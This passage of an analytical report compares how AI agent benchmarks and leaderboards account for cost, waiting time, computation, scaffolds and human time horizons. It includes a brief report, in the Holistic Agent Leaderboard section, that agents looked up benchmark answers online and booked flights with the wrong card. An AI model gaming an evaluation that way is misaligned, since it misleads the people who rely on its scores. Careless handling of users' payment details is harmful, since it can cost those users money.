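Buyers naturally measure cost in dollars, but the dollar cost of a given score falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate the fall at 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The article summarises research by Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

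The cost of reaching a given score fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn against treating the estimates as exact. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the decline may come from investor subsidies.

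Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline between April 2024 and November 2025. They fitted

ln(cost) = *c*₀ + *c*₁ ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)] + *c*₂*t* + *ε*

where *s* is the score, *t* is time in years and *ε* is noise. The coefficient *c*₂ gives the change in cost at a fixed score. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
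|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three that tests agents, is wide enough to include a rise in costs, so this evidence doesn't support applying the 13-fold figure to agent tasks. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI used prices per token and ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the cost of whole answers, because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens.

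Meanwhile, running the best available model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, so some recent progress may have come from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the overall trend would take a model from 50% to about 79% in a year, but only to about 66% with cost held constant. Holding cost constant made less difference on the other two benchmarks. These are comparisons between models, so they share the weakness of all spending records. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, allowing for cost made no difference.

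Most of the fall in cost comes from new models rather than price cuts on old ones, at least for proprietary models. A ranking that shows an agent reaching 60% for a dollar a task may therefore still be correct about that agent a year later, but if costs fell 13-fold in that time, another agent would reach 60% for about 8 cents. Competition can also change the relative price of a whole category of models. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

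A dollar-based ranking needs a date and published counts of new input, cached input, output and text written to the cache, so that readers can apply a different price list. Gundlach and colleagues ask testers to publish resource use more widely for much the same reason.

An agent might have behaved differently at new prices, which limits what recalculating its costs can show. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tested whether models could choose the cheapest useful physical test. When the researchers lowered the price of one option from 2 to 1 and rescored the saved choices, one model's score rose from 36.5% to 46.5%. The model had seen only the original price, so the new score doesn't measure how it would respond to a cheaper option. This problem is smaller for agents that never see their costs.

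### Mean and median waiting times

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad gave four models 433 questions from Iranian doctoral entrance exams in electrical and computer engineering, once in Persian and once in English. The table comes from their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026).

| Model | Correct | Median time | Mean time | Median, text only | Median, with a figure |
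|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 71.7% | 32.0 s | 76.0 s | 17.4 s | 133.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 38.4 s | 62.8 s | 25.9 s | 72.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 45.3 s | 57.6 s | 41.0 s | 66.5 s |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 57.8 s | 77.5 s | 41.2 s | 98.1 s |

Grok is the fastest by median time but almost the slowest by mean time, by which Claude is the fastest. Grok answered text questions quickly but took very long on circuit diagrams and other figures, which appeared in 40% of the questions.

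The mean suits someone working through a long list one question at a time, because it determines the total time. A thousand such questions would take about 21 hours with Grok and 16 with Claude. Dividing the mean by accuracy gives the time per correct answer, which is about 80 seconds for Gemini and Claude, 97 for GPT-5 and 106 for Grok. The median better describes a typical wait, but a person with a deadline needs to know the share of answers that arrive before it. In this case, separate times for text and figures are more informative than the mean or the median, because they show which model to use for which question.

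All the times include queues, network delays and any web searches, because the researchers used the Perplexity website, in October 2025.

A buyer can also put a dollar value on waiting time. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) sets a price for each minute of delay and each mistake. On hard mathematics questions, reasoning models were generally the better choice when a mistake cost more than $10 and waiting cost up to $5 a minute. When waiting cost $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost more than $100 for reasoning models to be worth the delay.

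### Arithmetic operations

Counting the arithmetic operations inside a model keeps prices, discounts and server load from affecting the comparison. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) did this for 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They estimated the operations from each model's design instead of measuring them.

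The usual rule of thumb is two operations per token for every parameter the model uses. The researchers added the cost of attention, in which each new token is compared with all the earlier ones. For a prompt of *P* tokens and an answer of *G* tokens, this cost is

4*dL*[*P*² + *GP* + *G*(*G* + 1)/2]

where *d* is the model's internal width and *L* is the number of attention layers. In the models they used as examples, attention accounted for about 12% of operations at 4,000 tokens and over half at 32,000. A token late in a long piece of reasoning therefore takes more computation than an early one, which a token count ignores.

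Accuracy rose with computation and then levelled off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. The pattern also appears within a single model, gpt-oss-20b, at its three reasoning settings.

| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME25 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

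Each result comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but the AIME25 score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 30. According to the paper, 97% of models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

The best results for a given amount of computation usually came from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Operation counts understate the resources these models need, because the operator still needs enough memory for all the parameters. But the estimates can also overstate their computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so the rule of thumb gives roughly 6 billion operations. The paper's formula and listed settings give about 29 billion for one type of layer alone, possibly because the listed width already covers all the active experts. If the plots use that figure, they make the model look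 several times less efficient than it is.

Even a perfect count of a model's computation would still depend on how long the model tends to reason, so it wouldn't separate the amount of computation used from competence. Computation is a good unit for researchers comparing designs, but outsiders can't calculate it for proprietary models whose designs are secret.

### Tools and experiments

An agent may also pay for web searches, rent computers or run experiments, and none of this appears in its token count. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave agents two hours and an Nvidia H100 processor to make a language model run faster. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the processor would add $6 to each run on top of the cost of tokens.

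The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved an average speedup of 8.1 times, while a conventional search program that tried different settings for the same two hours achieved 11.5 times. Both had the same budget of processor time, but the search program used no tokens to choose settings because it didn't rely on a language model. A laboratory short of processors would learn more from comparing the two by processor time, while one worried about its bill would need to add the cost of tokens to the cost of processor time.

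## Leaderboards that plot score against cost

Once a tester has chosen a unit of cost, each agent becomes a point on a plot, with cost along the bottom and score up the side. One agent dominates another if it costs no more, scores at least as high, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier consists of the agents that no other agent dominates. A buyer who cares only about score and cost can ignore every agent off the frontier, at least for tasks like those in the test, though some agents on the frontier are poor buys too.

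### When a mixture beats an agent

Suppose a cheap agent scores 50% at $1 per task, a middle agent scores 60% at $3 and an expensive agent scores 80% at $5. Each higher score costs more, so all three are on the frontier. A buyer could instead send half the tasks, chosen at random, to the cheap agent and half to the expensive one. The average cost would be $3 and the average score 65%, 5 points more than the middle agent scores at the same cost. A buyer who needs only 60% could send a third of the tasks to the expensive agent and the rest to the cheap one, and pay an average of about $2.33 per task.

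Every mixture of two agents lies on the straight line between their points, and the middle agent is below that line. Some leaderboards therefore draw the frontier as a convex hull, the outline formed by straight lines between the best agents. They may also include doing nothing as an option, which costs nothing and scores zero. An agent that scored 20% at 50 cents would be on the plain frontier, but a buyer could score 25% for the same price by skipping half the tasks and giving the rest to the cheap agent.

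Random mixing suits a buyer who has many tasks and a limit on average spending, but it doesn't help one who can't spend more than $3 on any single task. If the expensive agent's advantage is mostly on hard tasks, and the buyer can roughly tell which those are, sending it those tasks could raise the score above 65% for the same average of $3 a task.

### Reaching the frontier by luck

Scores come from a limited number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. That is as large as the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

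If two agents both have a true success rate of 60% and one costs three times as much, the more expensive one needs only one more success than the other to reach the frontier. If their results are independent, it gets there about 47% of the time. With ten equally competent agents at ten different prices, about 2.7 would be on the frontier on average, although only the cheapest belongs there.

Agents tend to struggle with the same tasks, so testing them all on one set of tasks measures the differences between their scores more precisely than the scores themselves. A tester could also redraw the set of tasks at random many times and report how often each agent reaches the frontier, for example in 55% of redraws. A buyer would learn much more from that figure than from a point plotted on the frontier.

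### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They tried some models at two reasoning settings and used two scaffolds on some benchmarks. They calculated costs from token prices on 24 September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. They drew each frontier of score against cost as a convex hull that included the option of doing nothing.

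| Model and reasoning setting | Benchmarks where it reached the cost frontier |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5, medium | 4 of 9 |
| o4-mini, low | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 1 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 1 of 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 9 |

The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On average, under a third of the models tested were on a benchmark's frontier. If cost and score were unrelated among 12 agents, about three would still be on the plain frontier, so these sparse frontiers suggest that a high price was a poor predictor of a high score.

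Gemini's seven appearances don't show that it was usually a good agent. If a hull includes the option of doing nothing, the agent with the most points per dollar is always on it, even if that agent fails most tasks. A very low price gives a model a large advantage in points per dollar.

The models on the frontier also depended on whether Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars.

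#### Reasoning effort

The paper's abstract says that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The results show only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference and ties never occurred, chance alone would produce 21 or more such results about one time in five, and ties make this even more likely. The comparisons therefore show no consistent benefit from higher effort, but they aren't good evidence that it reduces accuracy. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a small amount for a long task.

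#### Scaffolds

GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 to run on Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites. Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and scored about two points lower. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as an example of how much scaffolds matter, but the model changed too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold cost difference came from the scaffold.

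Their comparisons of the same models with two scaffolds are more convincing. Scaffolds built for the benchmark scored higher than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. A model's position on the plot therefore depends on which scaffold the tester chose.

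A cost frontier can go out of date quickly. Opus 4.1 had reached the frontier only on CORE-Bench Hard, where its best listed result is 51.1% for $412. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard's website, Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold has since scored 77.8% for $87. The HAL team then corrected marking errors by hand, which raised the score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved. The team attributes much of the improvement to the scaffold, since Opus 4.5 did far worse with the old one.

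The website also has examples of wasted money. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, o3 with a tool-using scaffold scored 9.2% for $111. The smaller o4-mini, on its low setting and with a much simpler scaffold, scored the same for $1.74.

#### What the leaderboard leaves out

The plots don't include waiting time. The team ran hundreds of machines in parallel, and providers' rate limits caused delays that an ordinary user wouldn't face. Opus 4.1 is missing from Online Mind2Web because testing it would have cost an estimated $20,000, so the expensive end of that plot is incomplete.

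The score can also fail to show how an agent failed or succeeded. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card number both get zero. When Kapoor and colleagues examined the records, they found agents booking flights with the wrong card. They also found eight cases where an agent had looked up the benchmark's answers online, which can make an agent appear both cheap and competent.

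Princeton has recorded 26,597 runs but has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The leaderboard is therefore more useful as a well-documented experiment than as a current buying guide.

### ARC Prize and the cost of less effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, and agents score higher by finishing them in fewer actions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, plots score against cost and draws a line through each model's results at different reasoning settings. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for six settings and two scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning between calls, and the scaffold compresses long conversations.

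| Reasoning setting | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard (nearest $100) | Cost, adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

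With the standard scaffold, the maximum reasoning setting was both the cheapest and the best, so it dominates the other five. Lower settings probably cost more because a model that reasons less needs more turns to make progress and rereads its notes at each one, which adds to the cost. The reasoning setting doesn't limit spending. The cost is whatever the agent happened to spend, so the results don't show how Astra would do with a $10,000 limit.

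The scaffold mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning, and it cost less to run. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both scaffolds solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows the same pattern. It scored 100% only with the provider adapter, as *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains. With the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Either score would mislead a reader who didn't know the setup.

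The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes such a mistake. A widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with the adapter against the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in a different setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing conversations tripled GPT-5.6's scores, so some of the apparent progress between the two models came from a change of scaffold.

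ARC Prize now reports both setups. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal software, which suits a researcher comparing models. The adapter setup is closer to what a customer would use. Reporting both with labels is better than choosing one, because the 30-point gap between them is useful information.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the chart shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied literally, that rule would exclude all 12 of the GPT-6 Astra results above. When a model doesn't finish the test, the remaining tasks count as wrong, so a low score can again mean that the run was cut short.

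ARC Prize also holds contests in which every entry must run within the same fixed allowance of computation, so no entrant can win simply by buying more. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%.

### Averages over many kinds of work

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and plots it against the average cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and cost about 15% as much. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it cost about $4 per task.

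OpenAI's models make up most of the cost frontier, with some from Anthropic and Meta. Artificial Analysis also draws a frontier by output tokens, which doesn't count the tokens an agent reads. Claude Fable 5.2 is the only model on that frontier from a company other than OpenAI.

Price cuts alone can move a point a long way. OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens than for GPT-6 Astra's, and 60% less for cached input. An agent that reads 200,000 new tokens and 1.8 million cached ones and writes 20,000 would cost $4.80 at the old prices and $3.12 at the new ones, or 35% less for the same work.

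An average over many benchmarks is convenient for choosing a model for general use, but its frontier may differ from the frontier for any particular job. Leaderboards based on real use have the same problem.

Arena, a site where people use AI models on their own tasks and vote on the results, added cost figures to its Agent Arena after analysing more than 1.7 million sessions. It divides each session into tasks and calculates the cost of each one, counting only the first three. Later tasks cost more because the conversation has grown, and people stay longer with models they like, so including every task would make popular models look expensive.

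That correction is sensible, but it leaves out the long sessions in which an agent's handling of a growing conversation matters most. It also doesn't make the tasks equal, because users choose what to ask. A user who gives up on a poor model after one reply may create a very cheap "task". Arena points out that its figures come from real work, not a controlled benchmark. The vertical axis is a "net improvement score" rather than a success rate, so readers can't calculate a cost per success.

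Users can view the frontier at the 25th, 50th or 95th percentile of cost. This helps buyers who worry about occasional huge bills, which an average would hide. Users can also rank models separately for code, chat and office work. Some models that do well on code, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, rank more than twenty places lower on chat. Because 69% of tasks involve office work, the overall ranking is a poor guide for programmers.

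Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* plots accuracy against spending for agents that are tested in various environments but not tuned for each environment. This suits a buyer who wants one agent for everything and won't adapt it. The scaffold comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that such scores understate what the same models could do with software built for a specific task.

### EEGAgentBench

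*EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on 1,072 tasks that use recordings of the brain's electrical activity, such as finding seizures and labelling sleep stages. For the 19 models whose public prices could be compared, running the whole benchmark cost between $15 and $2,397. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.463 out of 1.

The table shows the models at or near the frontier. Costs follow from the published token counts and prices.

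| Model | Overall score | Cost | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B | 0.402 | $15 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.459 | $26 | 328 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.491 | $48 | 102 |
| Hy3 | 0.492 | $60 | 346 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.530 | $94 | 283 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.631 | $724 | 132 |

Wu and colleagues list all of these except Hy3 as the frontier. By plain dominance, Hy3 belongs there too, because nothing cheaper scored higher. But like the $3 agent in the earlier example, it falls below the straight line between two other models, here MiMo and MiniMax. At $60, that line gives a score of about 0.50. Hy3's lead over MiMo is also tiny. One more right answer among the 38 medical-knowledge questions would raise a model's overall score by 0.004, four times Hy3's lead, and each model attempted each task only once.

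MiniMax-M3 scored 0.530 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.631, but MiniMax-M3 cost only 13% as much. The value of that saving depends on the task. The two models scored the same on the medical questions, but on sleep staging GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.492 and MiniMax-M3 only 0.229. Someone who wanted to analyse overnight recordings would get little use from the cheaper model.

The costs exclude the computers that run the analysis tools and are based on full price for every input token. Using full prices matters less to the comparison if both providers offer similar caching discounts. If 90% of the input had been cached at a tenth of the price, GPT-5.6-sol would have cost about $198 and MiniMax about $27, or 14% as much. But if only GPT-5.6-sol had the discount, MiniMax would have cost 47% as much as GPT-5.6-sol.

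GPT-5.6-sol also used fewer than half as many tokens as MiniMax, so it dominates MiniMax on a plot of score against tokens. MiniMax is on the cost frontier only because its price per token is low.

The plot may omit a better bargain than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.485 with only 27 million tokens, but it wasn't among the 19 models with comparable prices. At the prices listed for a larger model in the same family, it would have cost about $15, which would push DeepSeek-V4-Flash off the frontier.

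### Summarising a score curve

All these leaderboards plot what agents spent under particular settings. If a tester measured each agent's whole score curve, *s*(*x*), they could summarise it in several ways:

- Score at a fixed cost is *s*(*x*) at one chosen budget.
- Score at the plateau is the score where the curve flattens.
- Cost at a fixed score is the smallest budget with which the agent reaches a target.
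- Returns to spending measure how much the score rises when the budget does, for example in points per tenfold increase.
- Score net of cost subtracts what the agent spends, at the budget that suits the buyer best.

For the last one, if each success is worth *V* dollars, a simple version is

net score = the highest value of *s*(*x*) − *x*/*V* over all budgets *x*

The table applies these measures to the large, slow agent and the small, fast agent from the first section. With budgets of $0.10, $1 and $10, the large agent scored 20%, 60% and 80%, and the small one scored 45%, 55% and 56%. The costs for a fixed score assume that scores change linearly with the logarithm of the budget, and the net scores use only the three tested budgets.

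| Measure | Large, slow agent | Small, fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 | 60% | 55% |
| Score at the plateau | Still rising at $10 | About 56% |
| Cost of scoring 50% | $0.56 | $0.32 |
| Cost of scoring 70% | $3.16 | Not reached |
| Gain from $1 to $10 | 20 points | 1 point |
| Net score if a success is worth $5 | 40% | 43% |
| Net score if a success is worth $20 | 55% | 50% |

Score at a fixed cost suits a buyer whose budget is already settled, or a contest.

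Score at the plateau suits a safety evaluator, but the large agent doesn't reach a plateau within the tested range.

Cost at a fixed score is useful to buyers who need a minimum standard and to researchers who track how quickly a given level of performance becomes cheaper. The choice of target matters because an agent that can't reach it at any price has no finite cost. The small agent is the cheaper way to reach 50%, but it can't reach 70%.

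Returns to spending are useful for deciding whether to raise a budget, but they can't be used alone to choose an agent, because they don't measure how good it was to begin with. This is especially true of elasticity, which compares proportional changes in score and cost. Raising the budget from ten cents to a dollar tripled the large agent's score. An agent whose score rose from 1% to 3% with the same budget increase would have the same elasticity and still fail nearly every task.

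Score net of cost is the closest measure to what a buyer needs, because it lets each agent use its best budget. But the buyer has to know what a success is worth, and the ranking in the table reverses when that value goes from $5 to $20. A leaderboard could let readers enter their own value. Score net of cost also treats every success as equally valuable, which isn't true for someone who needs near-perfect reliability.

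None of these numbers can replace the curve for every reader, but readers can calculate all of them from the curve, at least within the range of budgets the tester covered.

### Brown's case for publishing curves

That is a practical argument for evaluating models with curves of performance against computation, as OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposed in a talk. Brown argues that longer reasoning, scaffolds and groups of cooperating models keep raising scores as spending rises. Brown also proposed that preparedness frameworks, the rules AI companies set for handling dangerous abilities, should allow for realistic heavy spending. AISI is similarly concerned that underestimating agents matters more as people give them harder tasks and more autonomy.

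The main objection is expense, which Brown acknowledges. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Signal to Noise, Brown explains that an accurate evaluation can require dozens of queries on hundreds of problems. Measuring what a model can do with $1 million of computation per query might therefore cost billions of dollars per release. For example, 30 queries on each of 100 problems would cost $3 billion.

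Most readers don't need the million-dollar end of the curve, but even ordinary curves are expensive to produce. *Work smart more than hard, to expand the pareto frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows results from a suite of 113 long tasks that costs roughly $700 to run once. Each point required four runs, or about $2,800, so six points for one model would cost nearly $17,000. Testers could save much of this by using McFadyen and colleagues' method of reading the score at every smaller budget from one set of long runs. They could also keep the largest budgets for a few tasks that agents fail on smaller budgets, where more money could make a difference.

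Comparability is harder to fix because companies define their own reasoning settings. In the same post, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 seemed to follow similar curves, but GPT-5.5's high settings produced fewer tokens, according to the post because OpenAI wanted to limit costs. If a leaderboard tested each model only at its top setting, Fable would look more competent, when it might only have been further along much the same curve.

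A scaffold designed for short runs may also waste a large budget. These problems are good reasons to label the horizontal axis carefully and record the scaffold and settings. Single scores don't avoid them, because they depend on the same choices without showing them.

### What one point per agent can't show

A plot with one point per agent reveals heavy spending that a list of scores would hide, and shows which agents were poor value as tested. That may be enough for a buyer who will use an agent with its default settings on similar tasks.

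A plot of score against cost can't show how the same agent would score with a larger or smaller budget. Suppose a leaderboard tests a large agent only at $10 per task, where it scores 80%, and a small agent only at ten cents, where it scores 45%. Both are on the frontier. A buyer with an average of $1 per task could use the line between them, sending about one task in eleven to the large agent and the rest to the small one, and expect a score of 48%. The large agent would score 60% if limited to $1 on every task, but the plot doesn't show this better option because nobody tested it.

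Dominance can mislead for the same reason. If the leaderboard tested both agents at ten cents, the small agent would dominate, scoring 45% to the large agent's 20%. A buyer might then dismiss the large agent, although only that agent can reach 80%.

The line along the frontier connects different agents, so it shows what a buyer gets by switching to a more expensive agent, not by giving the same agent more to spend. Joining one model's points at different reasoning settings is an improvement, but the GPT-6 Astra results show that those settings don't control spending. To measure how an agent's score changes with its budget, a tester has to run the same agent with the same scaffold at several enforced budgets.

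## Comparisons with human time and pay

A score curve helps a buyer choose between two agents. To choose between an agent and a person, the buyer also needs to know how long the person would take to do the same work and what they would charge. Human time is also easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark, which is partly why METR's time horizon is widely quoted as a measure of AI progress.

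### How to measure a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from single decisions that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, to tasks that take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task's length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length when they had no usable times.

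Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)])

Here *t* is the task's length in human time and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The formula resembles the 2PL, but the logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty, and the slope varies by agent instead of by task.

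If *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.6, the agent should complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The set of tasks has since grown to 228, of which 31 take at least eight hours, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Even so, the set is nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Statistical choices also affect the results more when agents complete nearly every task. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time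 horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

### What the hours mean

Time horizons measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation ignores how long agents take. METR doesn't publish agents' running times because they depend so much on the provider and the setup, but it says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

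The agent's spending doesn't enter the formula either. Suppose one agent needs ten minutes and $1 for a two-hour task, while another needs five hours and $100. If they succeed equally often on every task, they have the same horizon. A time horizon therefore doesn't separate competence from success that depended on extra time or spending, and a small model's speed and low cost don't lengthen its horizon.

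How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. If those few issues are typical, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who already knows the code.

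Counting only successful attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people tend to give up before they succeed. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, since contractors could often earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another. The researchers calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

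The same proportional increase in a horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI on average. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### A generous token limit

METR wants to know the best an agent can do, so it tries to set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. For most of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, success rates levelled off far below the limit. METR now checks after each set of runs whether the model had enough tokens.

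Measuring an agent's horizon at the plateau suits a safety evaluator, but newer agents may not plateau at any limit testers can afford, as AISI's much longer horizons at larger token caps suggest. The result also leaves out cost, so a buyer can't tell whether the agent needed $1 or $1,000 per task.

Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of their runs with the pay of a Google engineer, which they put at $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have. Most successful runs could therefore have cost much more and still been cheaper than the engineer, but the comparison didn't establish whether each new generation of models was costing a larger share of the engineer's pay.

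### Did spending buy the longer horizons?

An agent's cost per task can rise just because it is completing longer tasks. Suppose its horizon grows from one hour to ten, and the cost of a task at the horizon grows from $4 to $40. The agent still costs $4 per hour of human work, so it is as cheap relative to a person as before. If the cost grows to $400 instead, the agent costs ten times as much per hour of human work, and some of the longer horizon may be due to the extra spending.

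The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), tried to find out which of these was happening. METR's total spending couldn't answer the question, because METR often let runs continue long after they had reached the plateau. Ord instead used a METR chart that showed the horizon each model reached with different budgets per task. If *h*(*x*) is the horizon with a budget of *x*, then

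hourly cost = *x* / *h*(*x*)

Ord calls the budget with the lowest hourly cost the model's "sweet spot". Beyond it, each extra dollar lengthens the horizon by less and less. The "saturation point" is the budget at which spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| Agent | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau |
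| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon |

A human engineer on the same chart cost about $120 an hour. By this method, o3 at its full horizon cost nearly three times as much as a person and would fail half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs, and that practical uses of agents would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

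Ord acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of the older, expensive o1. The true figures could be several times lower, which matters because GPT-5 and o3 have the highest costs in the table.

A reanalysis posted on an online forum in 2026 used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each run, its author estimated the cost from the token count and divided it by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Among successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the median cost was about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. Longer tasks didn't cost more relative to human pay than shorter ones.

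The same author also calculated how quickly horizons would have grown under a spending cap. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

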